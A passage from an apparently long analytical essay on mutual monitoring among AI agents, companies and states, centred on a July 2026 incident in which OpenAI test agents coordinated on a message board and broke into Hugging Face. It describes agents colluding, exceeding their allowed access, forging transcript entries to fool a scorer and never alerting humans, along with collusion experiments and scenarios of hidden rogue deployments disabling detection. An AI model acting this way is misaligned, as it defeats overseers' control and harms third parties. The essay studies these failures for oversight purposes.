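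They based the market on an earlier experiment with two firms and two products. The price of each product is 100 minus half the total quantity on sale. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the product that costs less to make is different for each firm. If the firms compete in both products, each makes about 47 units of the one that costs it 40 and 27 of the other. Prices settle at about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only the product that costs it 40, it can sell 60 units at 70 and earn 1,800. Buyers then get fewer goods at higher prices. Language models in the earlier experiment had learned to divide the market in roughly this way without exchanging messages.

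Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions: no rules against collusion, a written ban in the firms' instructions, and public rules that a separate program enforced. The program checked for signs of a divided market and responded with warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspension. It also reported each firm's standing to it every round. The researchers ran each condition 90 times and scored collusion from 0 to 4, based on how much each firm specialized and how much one firm dominated each product.

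| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference overall, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it. Pairing models from different companies did not help much either, so diversity alone would not have protected buyers. Collusion fell in all six pairings under the enforced rules.

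The researchers explain this by deterrence, which again depends on both the size of a penalty and the chance of receiving it. In the example, dividing the market gains each firm about 356 a round. A fine of 35% of 1,800, or 630, would deter a firm only if it were imposed at least 56% of the time. A fine of 75% would need to be imposed only about 26% of the time.

No firm in this market reported the other, since the program did all the detecting and punishing. But a firm that kept selling its rival's best product restrained that rival by limiting its power over the price. The same models did this more under one set of rules than under another, so their willingness to restrain a peer depended on the rules as well as on their training.

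The program fined firms for much the same patterns that the researchers used to score collusion, so both might have missed subtler cooperation. The program could also simply deduct a fine from a firm's profits. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a weaker measure, telling agents that somebody would monitor their behaviour or thoughts. This generally reduced collusion only slightly, and in one case collusion increased.

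### Checkers who stop checking

Penalties worked less well in an October experiment in which the AIs had to check each other. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), pairs of agents reviewed each other's assessments of computer code over many rounds. A rule forbade them to approve anything unless they had seen the complete record of their partner's work, but their messages were far too short to hold it, so agents that obeyed had to reject everything. Approval usually earned more reward, because the agents were rewarded when a verdict matched the true quality of the work. Many pairs soon approved each other's work without seeing the record.

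Cahyono then took pairs that had formed this habit and changed one thing at a time. After a notice that the rewards had ended, both members of a pair still approved in 56% of rounds for GPT-6-Luna, 100% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 97% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An unexplained penalty had no significant effect. A message that named the violation reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate from 83% to 19%, but the other two models' rates stayed above 80%.

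Replacing one agent did not stop the other from approving unverified work. Once the rewards had stopped, the remaining agents still approved such work in more than half of their verdicts, though the newcomers never did. When the rewards continued, many newcomers began to do it too. Erasing both agents' memories ended the behavior in every case, which gives some support to Drexler's preference for AIs that forget.

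However, when Cahyono planted faulty work and let these agents send complete records, they approved only 2 of the 135 faulty pieces, so they were not covering up for each other. They had learned to ignore a rule they could not follow. Companies that promise to monitor one another but withhold the necessary records could teach their AIs the same habit.

Rival developers could avoid several of these problems. Their AIs would have little history of friendly cooperation with the leader. The developers could also give them a narrow factual question, fresh memories, full records and someone authorized to receive a report. None of the experiments combined all these conditions, or tested them on a monitor that believed its report would stop a dangerous rival. Developers who intend to rely on AI informers could plant offences, as Cahyono did, and count how often the informers report them while believing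 the consequences are real.

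## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack it or to work together. The agents could see what the others were doing and often recognized that it was wrong. The incident therefore shows how some current AIs behave when they witness misconduct without having been asked to report it.

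OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AIs under control. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, 26 August.

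### From an impossible task to an attack

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to use a specific weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to complete as instructed. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them found that it could leave messages in a shared system that supplied the agents with software, and it asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages there.

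The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts, the records of what each agent had done, and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. OpenAI had set up no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat it. They all had the same false belief from the same source, so a vote among them, as in Waser's scheme, would not have corrected it.

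The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full abilities.

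### Objections and silence

Many agents wrote in their private reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. One of them carried on anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that refused to take any part. It worked out that another agent had probably uploaded malicious data to Hugging Face, judged the activity malicious and decided not to join in. They do not say what it did next. Their search of the transcripts found no agent that alerted a human, so this one apparently did not report what it had found, and the attack continued.

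The investigators may have missed other refusals, since they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for some of their questions about the agents' scruples. Their data might also omit agents that noticed the message board but never opened it. But refusals cannot have been common, because more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began joined the attack, some perhaps only briefly. At most 53 stayed out, and some of those may have been busy with something else.

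Some agents took part but limited what they would do. One had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to use the key for that, but kept using credentials it had no right to. Another had gained access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask politely for access. It first asked the other agents to consent or veto. One vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the agent that had asked obeyed. The veto came from the handle of the agent that had found the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

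So a single objection could stop an agent that had asked for permission and was prepared to wait. But another agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when nobody answered.

The investigators also searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that had thought of telling a human. They found ten possible cases, of which three to six were genuine, and none of those agents did so. One agent that found exposed credentials decided that reporting them was not its task. Another recognized a massive security breach and wondered whether it could notify anyone, but saw no user to tell. Neither looked for a way to report. A few agents instead raised their concerns with the other agents involved, on the message board, and one of them called for urgent containment after seeing a private key in some logs.

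The same agents readily warned one another about threats to their own project. They told newcomers not to look at the calculated flag, because they believed the scorer would disqualify any agent that had seen it. When one agent vanished after a risky experiment, others told everyone not to repeat the experiment. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages.

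Within five days, the agents had identities, vetoes, warnings and a shared record, which is much of what Brin wants for mutual accountability. They used these mostly to protect the plan from mistakes. They could see and understand what the others were doing, but they lacked the will to report it and had no one obvious to report it to.

### How coordinators won over the others

Most agents joined the attack without much persuasion. The investigators had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but did not have time to check its work closely. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help the other agents. Many had more than one motive. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after an agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Coordinators then divided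 the work into "lanes", and newcomers often picked one without asking whether it would help with their own task. One researcher suggested that agents trained to collaborate might have treated the coordinators' messages as instructions.

Coordinators had to work harder to persuade agents that had something to lose. One coordinator, which had a large budget for its own run, sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. It appointed recruiters to find agents near the end of their budgets and talk them into experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks.

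The recruiters argued that these agents had already seen the flag and so had no score left to lose, while the results could save hundreds of others. When one recruit agreed to an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours, a recruiter urged it to honour its commitment. In its reasoning, the recruit weighed a "gut" reluctance to waste its remaining budget against fairness and the value to the others, and decided to keep its word. The investigators could not confirm that it did. Another agent, told by the others to sacrifice its run, agreed that this was rational even though it still had a very large budget.

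In this incident, agents pressed one another to end their runs early for the good of the group. This does not look much like the peer-preservation experiments, in which models protected other AIs from shutdown. If the agents were loyal to anything, it was the joint project, and they would give up individual members for it.

The agents also had little reason to oppose one another. One agent could pass without preventing another from passing, and a way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. An agent that reported the others would have lost their help and gained nothing. By contrast, each rival developer has something to gain from exposing a leader that breaks the rules.

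Nearly all of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion were present as well. The agents had similar histories and aims, any of them could write to any other, and they dealt with one another repeatedly under lasting names. Their large number should have made collusion harder, but the plot did not need every agent, so one refusal did not harm it. Because the agents were copies of only two models, they may also have made only a couple of independent decisions between them.

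The incident is therefore strong evidence that people should not expect AIs to police one another unprompted. But these agents had no duty to report, nobody to report to and no reward for reporting, so the incident is weak evidence about monitors from different developers that have all three. The behavior was probably not just a quirk of one research model, since GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined in too, and Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar message boards among other companies' agents.

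### Who stopped it, and how long it took

The agents that led the attack stopped running before anyone is known to have acted against it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once. By early that day, all eleven that an AI analysis had ranked as the most important coordinators were gone. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they do not know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, about two days after agents first ran commands on its servers.

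OpenAI noticed even later. Its alarm on 19 July concerned intrusions into its own systems, and at first nobody connected them with Hugging Face. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out it was responsible the next day, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's agents had taken and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Hugging Face had announced the break-in four days earlier.

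People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem weeks before the breach, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The table is based on OpenAI's account.

| Date | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still using a board a month later |
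| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the shared software system | OpenAI replaced the system and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face had detected the intrusion | It cut off the agents' access |
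| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and traced the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The discovery on 20 July came 55 days after the first of these signs. In June, the responders saw the board and knew which test it came from, but did not think it serious enough to stop the run. In July they repaired the break-in, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not realize that the agents' communication mattered. A day after testing resumed, agents had set up a new board.

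Once agents could run commands on a single Hugging Face machine, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of machines. If they had wanted to do lasting damage, a two-day response would have been much too slow. An automatic monitor that read the agents' reasoning as they worked could have been quick enough, since many of them wrote excitedly about finding other agents. OpenAI says the guardrails on its commercial products would have recognized the activity as unsafe. If so, a dedicated monitor would have detected the activity within hours, whereas 700 witnesses never reported it.

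### Investigating with a participant's help

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Most of the transcripts were far too long for them to read, often many millions of tokens (word fragments), so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. This used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI, or roughly $300 a transcript, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check.

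The AI analysts often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a label that made the change look harmless. The first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second look, another AI analyst said the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change.

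The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they could not rule out that it had lied or deliberately misled them. They thought reading about so much cooperation among agents might have made it more likely to collude. A model from the same family as the agents it investigates can also share their assumptions without intending to deceive anyone, and the result may be much the same.

Plain mistakes were another problem. The first search for deception completely missed the ways the agents had developed to make a transcript show one command when they had run another. A later search found these false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but still missed some known cases. All 96 were apparently small tests. The agents had been trying to fool the scorer, but the false entries were in the same records that people would read.

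The finding that no agent told a human also depends on this sort of search. A model biased in the agents' favor would probably have reported any that behaved well, so bias is unlikely to have hidden many whistleblowers, though careless searching could have. The reassuring finding that agents only rarely thought about hiding from people is more doubtful, because the same bias would have led the model to overlook bad conduct.

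Some readers asked why the investigators had not used another company's model, and Wijk and colleagues do not say whether OpenAI would have allowed it. Having a rival's model read even a small sample of the transcripts, or including a few transcripts with planted offences, would have given some idea of how much GPT-5.6 Sol missed.

### Critics, and Cotra's own reading

OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the seven questions the investigators could answer. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They also could not examine the later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems or access the research model, which OpenAI had locked away even from its own researchers.

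OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning, and the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit that they worried a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

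Several critics concluded that nobody should call such an investigation independent, and one wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that American transport accident investigators have. Another argued that the investigators should have withdrawn once they learned that the agents' cooperation began before the period they could study. This is a fair objection to any account of causes, because agents had been leaving one another messages since May and the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July.

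The objection matters less for the counts. OpenAI's first selection of about 285 transcripts contained only around 30% of the relevant activity. After the investigators pointed out the gap, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a set that covered more than 90%. The investigators then traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had posted them.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR investigators, gave a more alarming interpretation in her own name. In cases known six months earlier, a single agent might edit the tests it was supposed to pass. Compared with those, she wrote, this incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expected agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden group of copies inside an AI company within another six months. The group could then disable the systems meant to detect it and draw in newer, more capable models. One reader objected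 that AIs would not have most of the means of seizing power that soon, but her six-month forecast covered only establishing the hidden group.

"More than halfway" is an impression, since nobody can measure how close a takeover is. These agents were trying to pass a test, not to take control of OpenAI, and hundreds of them together failed to find out that they could already pass it. Her concern about newer models is harder to dismiss, because developers would probably use those models to watch the older ones. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model came across keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the shared software system. OpenAI's account does not mention anyone having to recruit them.

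## Mutual monitoring among states and companies

Unlike the agents at OpenAI, rival companies and governments gain when somebody stops a leader. They also have means that agents on a message board lack, including lawsuits and missiles. Governments faced a similar problem in 1945, when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Historians give several reasons why the American government did not use this 49-month lead to rule the world, and the simplest is that it had very few bombs. It had nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. All were unassembled, and a crew of 39 needed more than two days to put one together. In May 1949 an American military study concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself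 force a surrender or seriously slow a Soviet advance into western Europe.

American voters also wanted their soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to 1.5 million in two years. President Truman came to see the bomb as different in kind from other weapons and kept it in civilian custody. His officials thought they had plenty of time. In July 1949 the CIA put the most likely date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1953. It repeated this estimate on 20 September, three weeks after the Soviet test, although an American aircraft had already collected radioactive dust from the explosion.

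Some people wanted to exploit America's nuclear lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. American officials later considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb.

Bostrom's reasons why an AI might use a lead differently fit this case well. Truman had to persuade Congress, and his generals disagreed, while copies of one AI with one aim would have neither difficulty. People also tend to value additional resources less as they gain more. Suppose a leader holds 50 of 100 units of resources and can gamble on getting all 100 or losing everything. An AI that values every unit equally should gamble if its chance of winning is above 50%. A person whose satisfaction grows with the square root of what they own should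 refuse unless the chance is above 71%. The shortage of bombs would have restrained an AI too, but an AI set on domination would presumably have spent the 49 months building more.

The United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production and inspect the rest. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would dispose of its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In December, a United Nations commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it got no further in the Security Council.

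Baruch's plan drew on an earlier American report that dealt with a problem AI inspectors will also have. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can look much like one that makes material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess the owner's intent. If only the international authority may run such plants, any other plant is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The AI equivalent would be an agency with the sole right to run the largest data centres.

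The plan failed mainly because each side would have been vulnerable while it waited for the other to act. Stalin was already building a bomb, and inspectors would have found the sites. In practice, the Soviet Union monitored the American program with spies, and the United States used air filters to detect fallout from Soviet nuclear tests. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, gave the Soviet Union its design, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. A follower can use such espionage both to learn how far ahead the leader is and to help itself catch up.

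*Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, from the African Futures and Innovation programme, argues that parity probably has to come before any agreement on AI, because the superpowers negotiated lasting nuclear controls only after the Soviet Union had caught up. The failure of the Baruch Plan, proposed when only the United States had nuclear weapons, fits this argument. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed 19 years after the first Soviet test, and only after the Cuban missile crisis. Parity in AI might not last nearly that long.

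### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Hendrycks, former Google CEO Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Wang think states can restrain one another without a treaty. A state that races to build superintelligence endangers every other state, because it could lose control of the AI or keep control and use it against them. Its rivals will therefore sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects this has little reason to start. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

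They describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

| Step | What a state might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' messages, break into their phones and study their sites |
| Covert sabotage | Steal the model, spoil its training or make its chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Delete code, or disable a data centre's cooling or power supply |
| Physical attack | Strike data centres or the power plants that serve them |
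| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centres, or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

The threat works only if the leader cannot protect its project. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals would have years to sabotage the construction, and hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise the finished site.

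To keep the standoff stable, each side should know the escalation ladder and know that the other is prepared to climb it, so that nobody mistakes an attack on a training run for the start of a war. States should build large data centres far from cities and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments. They should also agree not to fortify their projects, as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Inspections would help them distinguish a data centre used in a bid for dominance from one that answers customers' questions. An AI could do some of the inspecting, because it could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the site was complying.

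Punishment has to come earlier under MAIM than under the nuclear doctrine it is named after. A country could retaliate from its submarines after a nuclear attack, so it didn't need to predict one. But if it waits until a rival has a superintelligence, it may have nothing left to retaliate with, so MAIM depends on noticing the danger early. In a reply to critics later in 2025, Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, said that the nuclear comparison was only approximate and that their case did not rest on it.

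### Whether the threat would work

Critics, including analysts at the research institute RAND and at Yudkowsky's institute, doubt that a state could see a bid for dominance coming. A nuclear test releases radioactive dust that can be detected across an ocean, but a better training method does not change how a data centre looks. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying on most AI companies would take only an undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the messaging program their staff use. They are probably right that spies could gain access, but understanding what they found would be harder. OpenAI's own staff saw signs of trouble in May 2026 and did not grasp what their agents were doing until late July.

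It is also unclear what would justify an attack. The best candidate in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all AI research without people. But companies hand over research gradually. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, and nobody has said whether rivals should act at 50%, 90% or 100%. A vague threshold may still deter a cautious government, which will stay well below it, but a government that believes it is about to win has more reason to test how far it can go.

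Rivals that attack suspected bids for dominance could often hit ordinary projects by mistake. Suppose one large project in ten is a real bid for dominance, and a rival's spies recognize 80% of real bids but misread 20% of ordinary projects. Out of 100 projects, they would flag eight real bids and 18 ordinary projects. If the rival attacked every project they flagged, more than two thirds of the attacks would hit projects that threatened nobody. If inspections reduced the misreadings to 2%, the spies would flag eight real bids and about two ordinary projects. The best argument for a leader to let inspectors in is that they protect it from being attacked by mistake.

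The period in which sabotage is both justified and possible might be short. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person, might speed up research tenfold even after allowing for bottlenecks. Chinese models have recently trailed American ones by about seven months. At ten times the speed, that gap would equal nearly six years of progress at the old pace. The follower would have to notice the change, convince its leaders and carry out an attack within a few months. It could best protect itself by placing saboteurs beforehand, but the leader might regard that as an attack.

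Escalation is the most serious objection, because the leading rivals have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer cyberattacks for this reason. Training runs often fail anyway, so sabotaging one might cause no diplomatic trouble. But a government that thinks its run failed by accident will not be deterred and will start again. An attack deters only if the victim recognizes it, and then the victim may want revenge. Milder attacks are therefore better at delaying a project than at discouraging one.

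Delay may still be useful. A follower that spoils a three-month training run gains up to three months to catch up, and one that also steals the model may close the gap for a while. The scheme's main strength is that it gives the monitors both the will and the power to act, which the AIs in the 2026 experiments mostly lacked. But the monitors would have to act quickly and on poor evidence, and a wrong guess could start a war.

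### Companies that test one another

Companies can look for faults in one another's models, though unlike states, they cannot use military force against a rival's data centres. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August. Each relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

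Anthropic and OpenAI each published unflattering results about their own models as well as their rival's. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, such as planning attacks, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 in many of the tests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

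The exercise would not have revealed a runaway winner, because both companies tested models that anyone could already use. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, was not among them. Neither company could do anything about a bad result except publish it. Each also depended on the other's goodwill for access. That month Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of use, although it said it would still allow safety tests.

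An outside organization can see more than a rival can, because a company risks less by showing its secrets to someone who doesn't compete with it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, one tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to work out how an evil Claude could set up unauthorized agents without getting caught.

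The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a report listing 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some escaped from test environments, faked results, or tried to cover their tracks. The main conclusion of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge.

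METR published this in May, about two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had taken part in the assessment, so it had as good a warning as any company could expect. The warning did not prevent the break-in. It was general, since METR could not have known which software system the agents would use to find one another, and METR had no power to make OpenAI change anything.

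Afterwards METR called for companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst. According to The Decoder, it wanted investigators to be able to interview staff, search the training data for similar behaviour and run all the models involved, which the investigators in August could not do. METR accepted that a full investigation might take weeks or months. That is reasonable for finding a cause but too slow to stop a leader that is growing rapidly.

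### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for independent auditors. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators need to work inside the developer. Outsiders have usually tested models shortly before release, but a model can do serious damage months earlier, while only its developer is using it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

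Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a team from METR access like an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may object publicly to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

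SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing only one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs permission to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the consulting company Accenture, also an evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic will pay it directly for the evaluations. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that no one who does other significant business with a laboratory should assess it. An evaluator that depends on a laboratory for future work has some of the same reasons to keep quiet as an AI that depends on its peers.

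OpenAI announced its programme a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organizations and gave each a defined task:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will spend four months there.
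- METR will examine misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error, and also plans to test the company's monitoring.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

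Altman had promised "employee-like access", and several researchers think the access given falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such programmes exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

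Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. This rule matters a good deal for a monitor because an employee who has noticed something alarming is the person most likely to know where the evaluators should look, and the least likely to want the company to hear about the conversation. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four choices are credible and the work worthwhile, but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. He notes that the company presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the earlier pledge.

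By the end of November, METR's team was working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's programme had just begun. If Apollo's four months started with the announcement, they will end in March 2027. Models will be about twice as capable by then if capability doubles every four months, so some of Apollo's findings will be about systems OpenAI has already replaced.

These programmes also don't assess what a rival would want to know, which is whether a company is pulling ahead. OpenAI's first assessments cover its models' conduct and its safeguards, and an evaluator could find both satisfactory while the company pulled steadily ahead of everyone else. METR is better placed than most to notice this because it works with both companies. It could in principle compare their progress without telling either one the other's secrets, which the companies could not do themselves, but neither has announced that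 it wants METR to do so. Relying on METR alone would also mean that anything it missed at one company, it would probably miss at the other.

Evaluators can tell the public what they find, but they can't order a company to change its conduct, as a court can. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But the suit came four months after the break-in, and it will presumably take far longer to decide.

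### The dialogue between the United States and China

After President Trump met President Xi in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government wrote "AI".

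In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel would also let them alert each other directly to serious incidents. It would probably be used mainly to prevent misunderstandings, for instance if one country's AI agents escaped and attacked the other's computers, as OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face. A government has less reason to retaliate if it hears quickly that an attack was an accident.

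Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Reports of the meeting do not mention inspections, limits on training or any way for either country to check whether a person approves the other's attacks.

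The dialogue lets each government see only what the other chooses to tell it. This helps with accidents, because both sides want to contain them, but it would not expose a bid for dominance that one side wanted to hide. For example, a government whose laboratory had found a way to speed up research tenfold would not regard the discovery as an incident to report.

Each side is also still trying to get ahead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Bessent told reporters that keeping the technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Export controls are one of the few measures now in force that directly affect the gap between competitors, and they widen it. The controls may be sensible if the United States is right that its own AI would be safer, but Chinese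 leaders who have read about MAIM might see them as part of the bid for dominance that sabotage is supposed to prevent.

Another meeting was due in Miami in mid-December. By the end of November, the agreement had produced a dialogue, a promised alert channel and a shared principle about military decisions, which was much less than Baruch's failed plan had proposed.

### How often inspectors would have to come

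If the two countries, or a group of companies, did agree to regular inspections, a leader's possible growth between visits would depend on how fast its ability doubled.

| Time between inspections | Doubling every year | Every four months | Every month | Every week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.01 times | 1.04 times | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| One month | 1.06 times | 1.2 times | 2 times | about 20 times |
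| Three months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 8 times | about 8,000 times |

If ability doubles every four months, a monthly inspection would find a leader about 20% more able than at the previous one. If ability doubled every week, inspectors would have to return about every two days to keep growth between visits that low.

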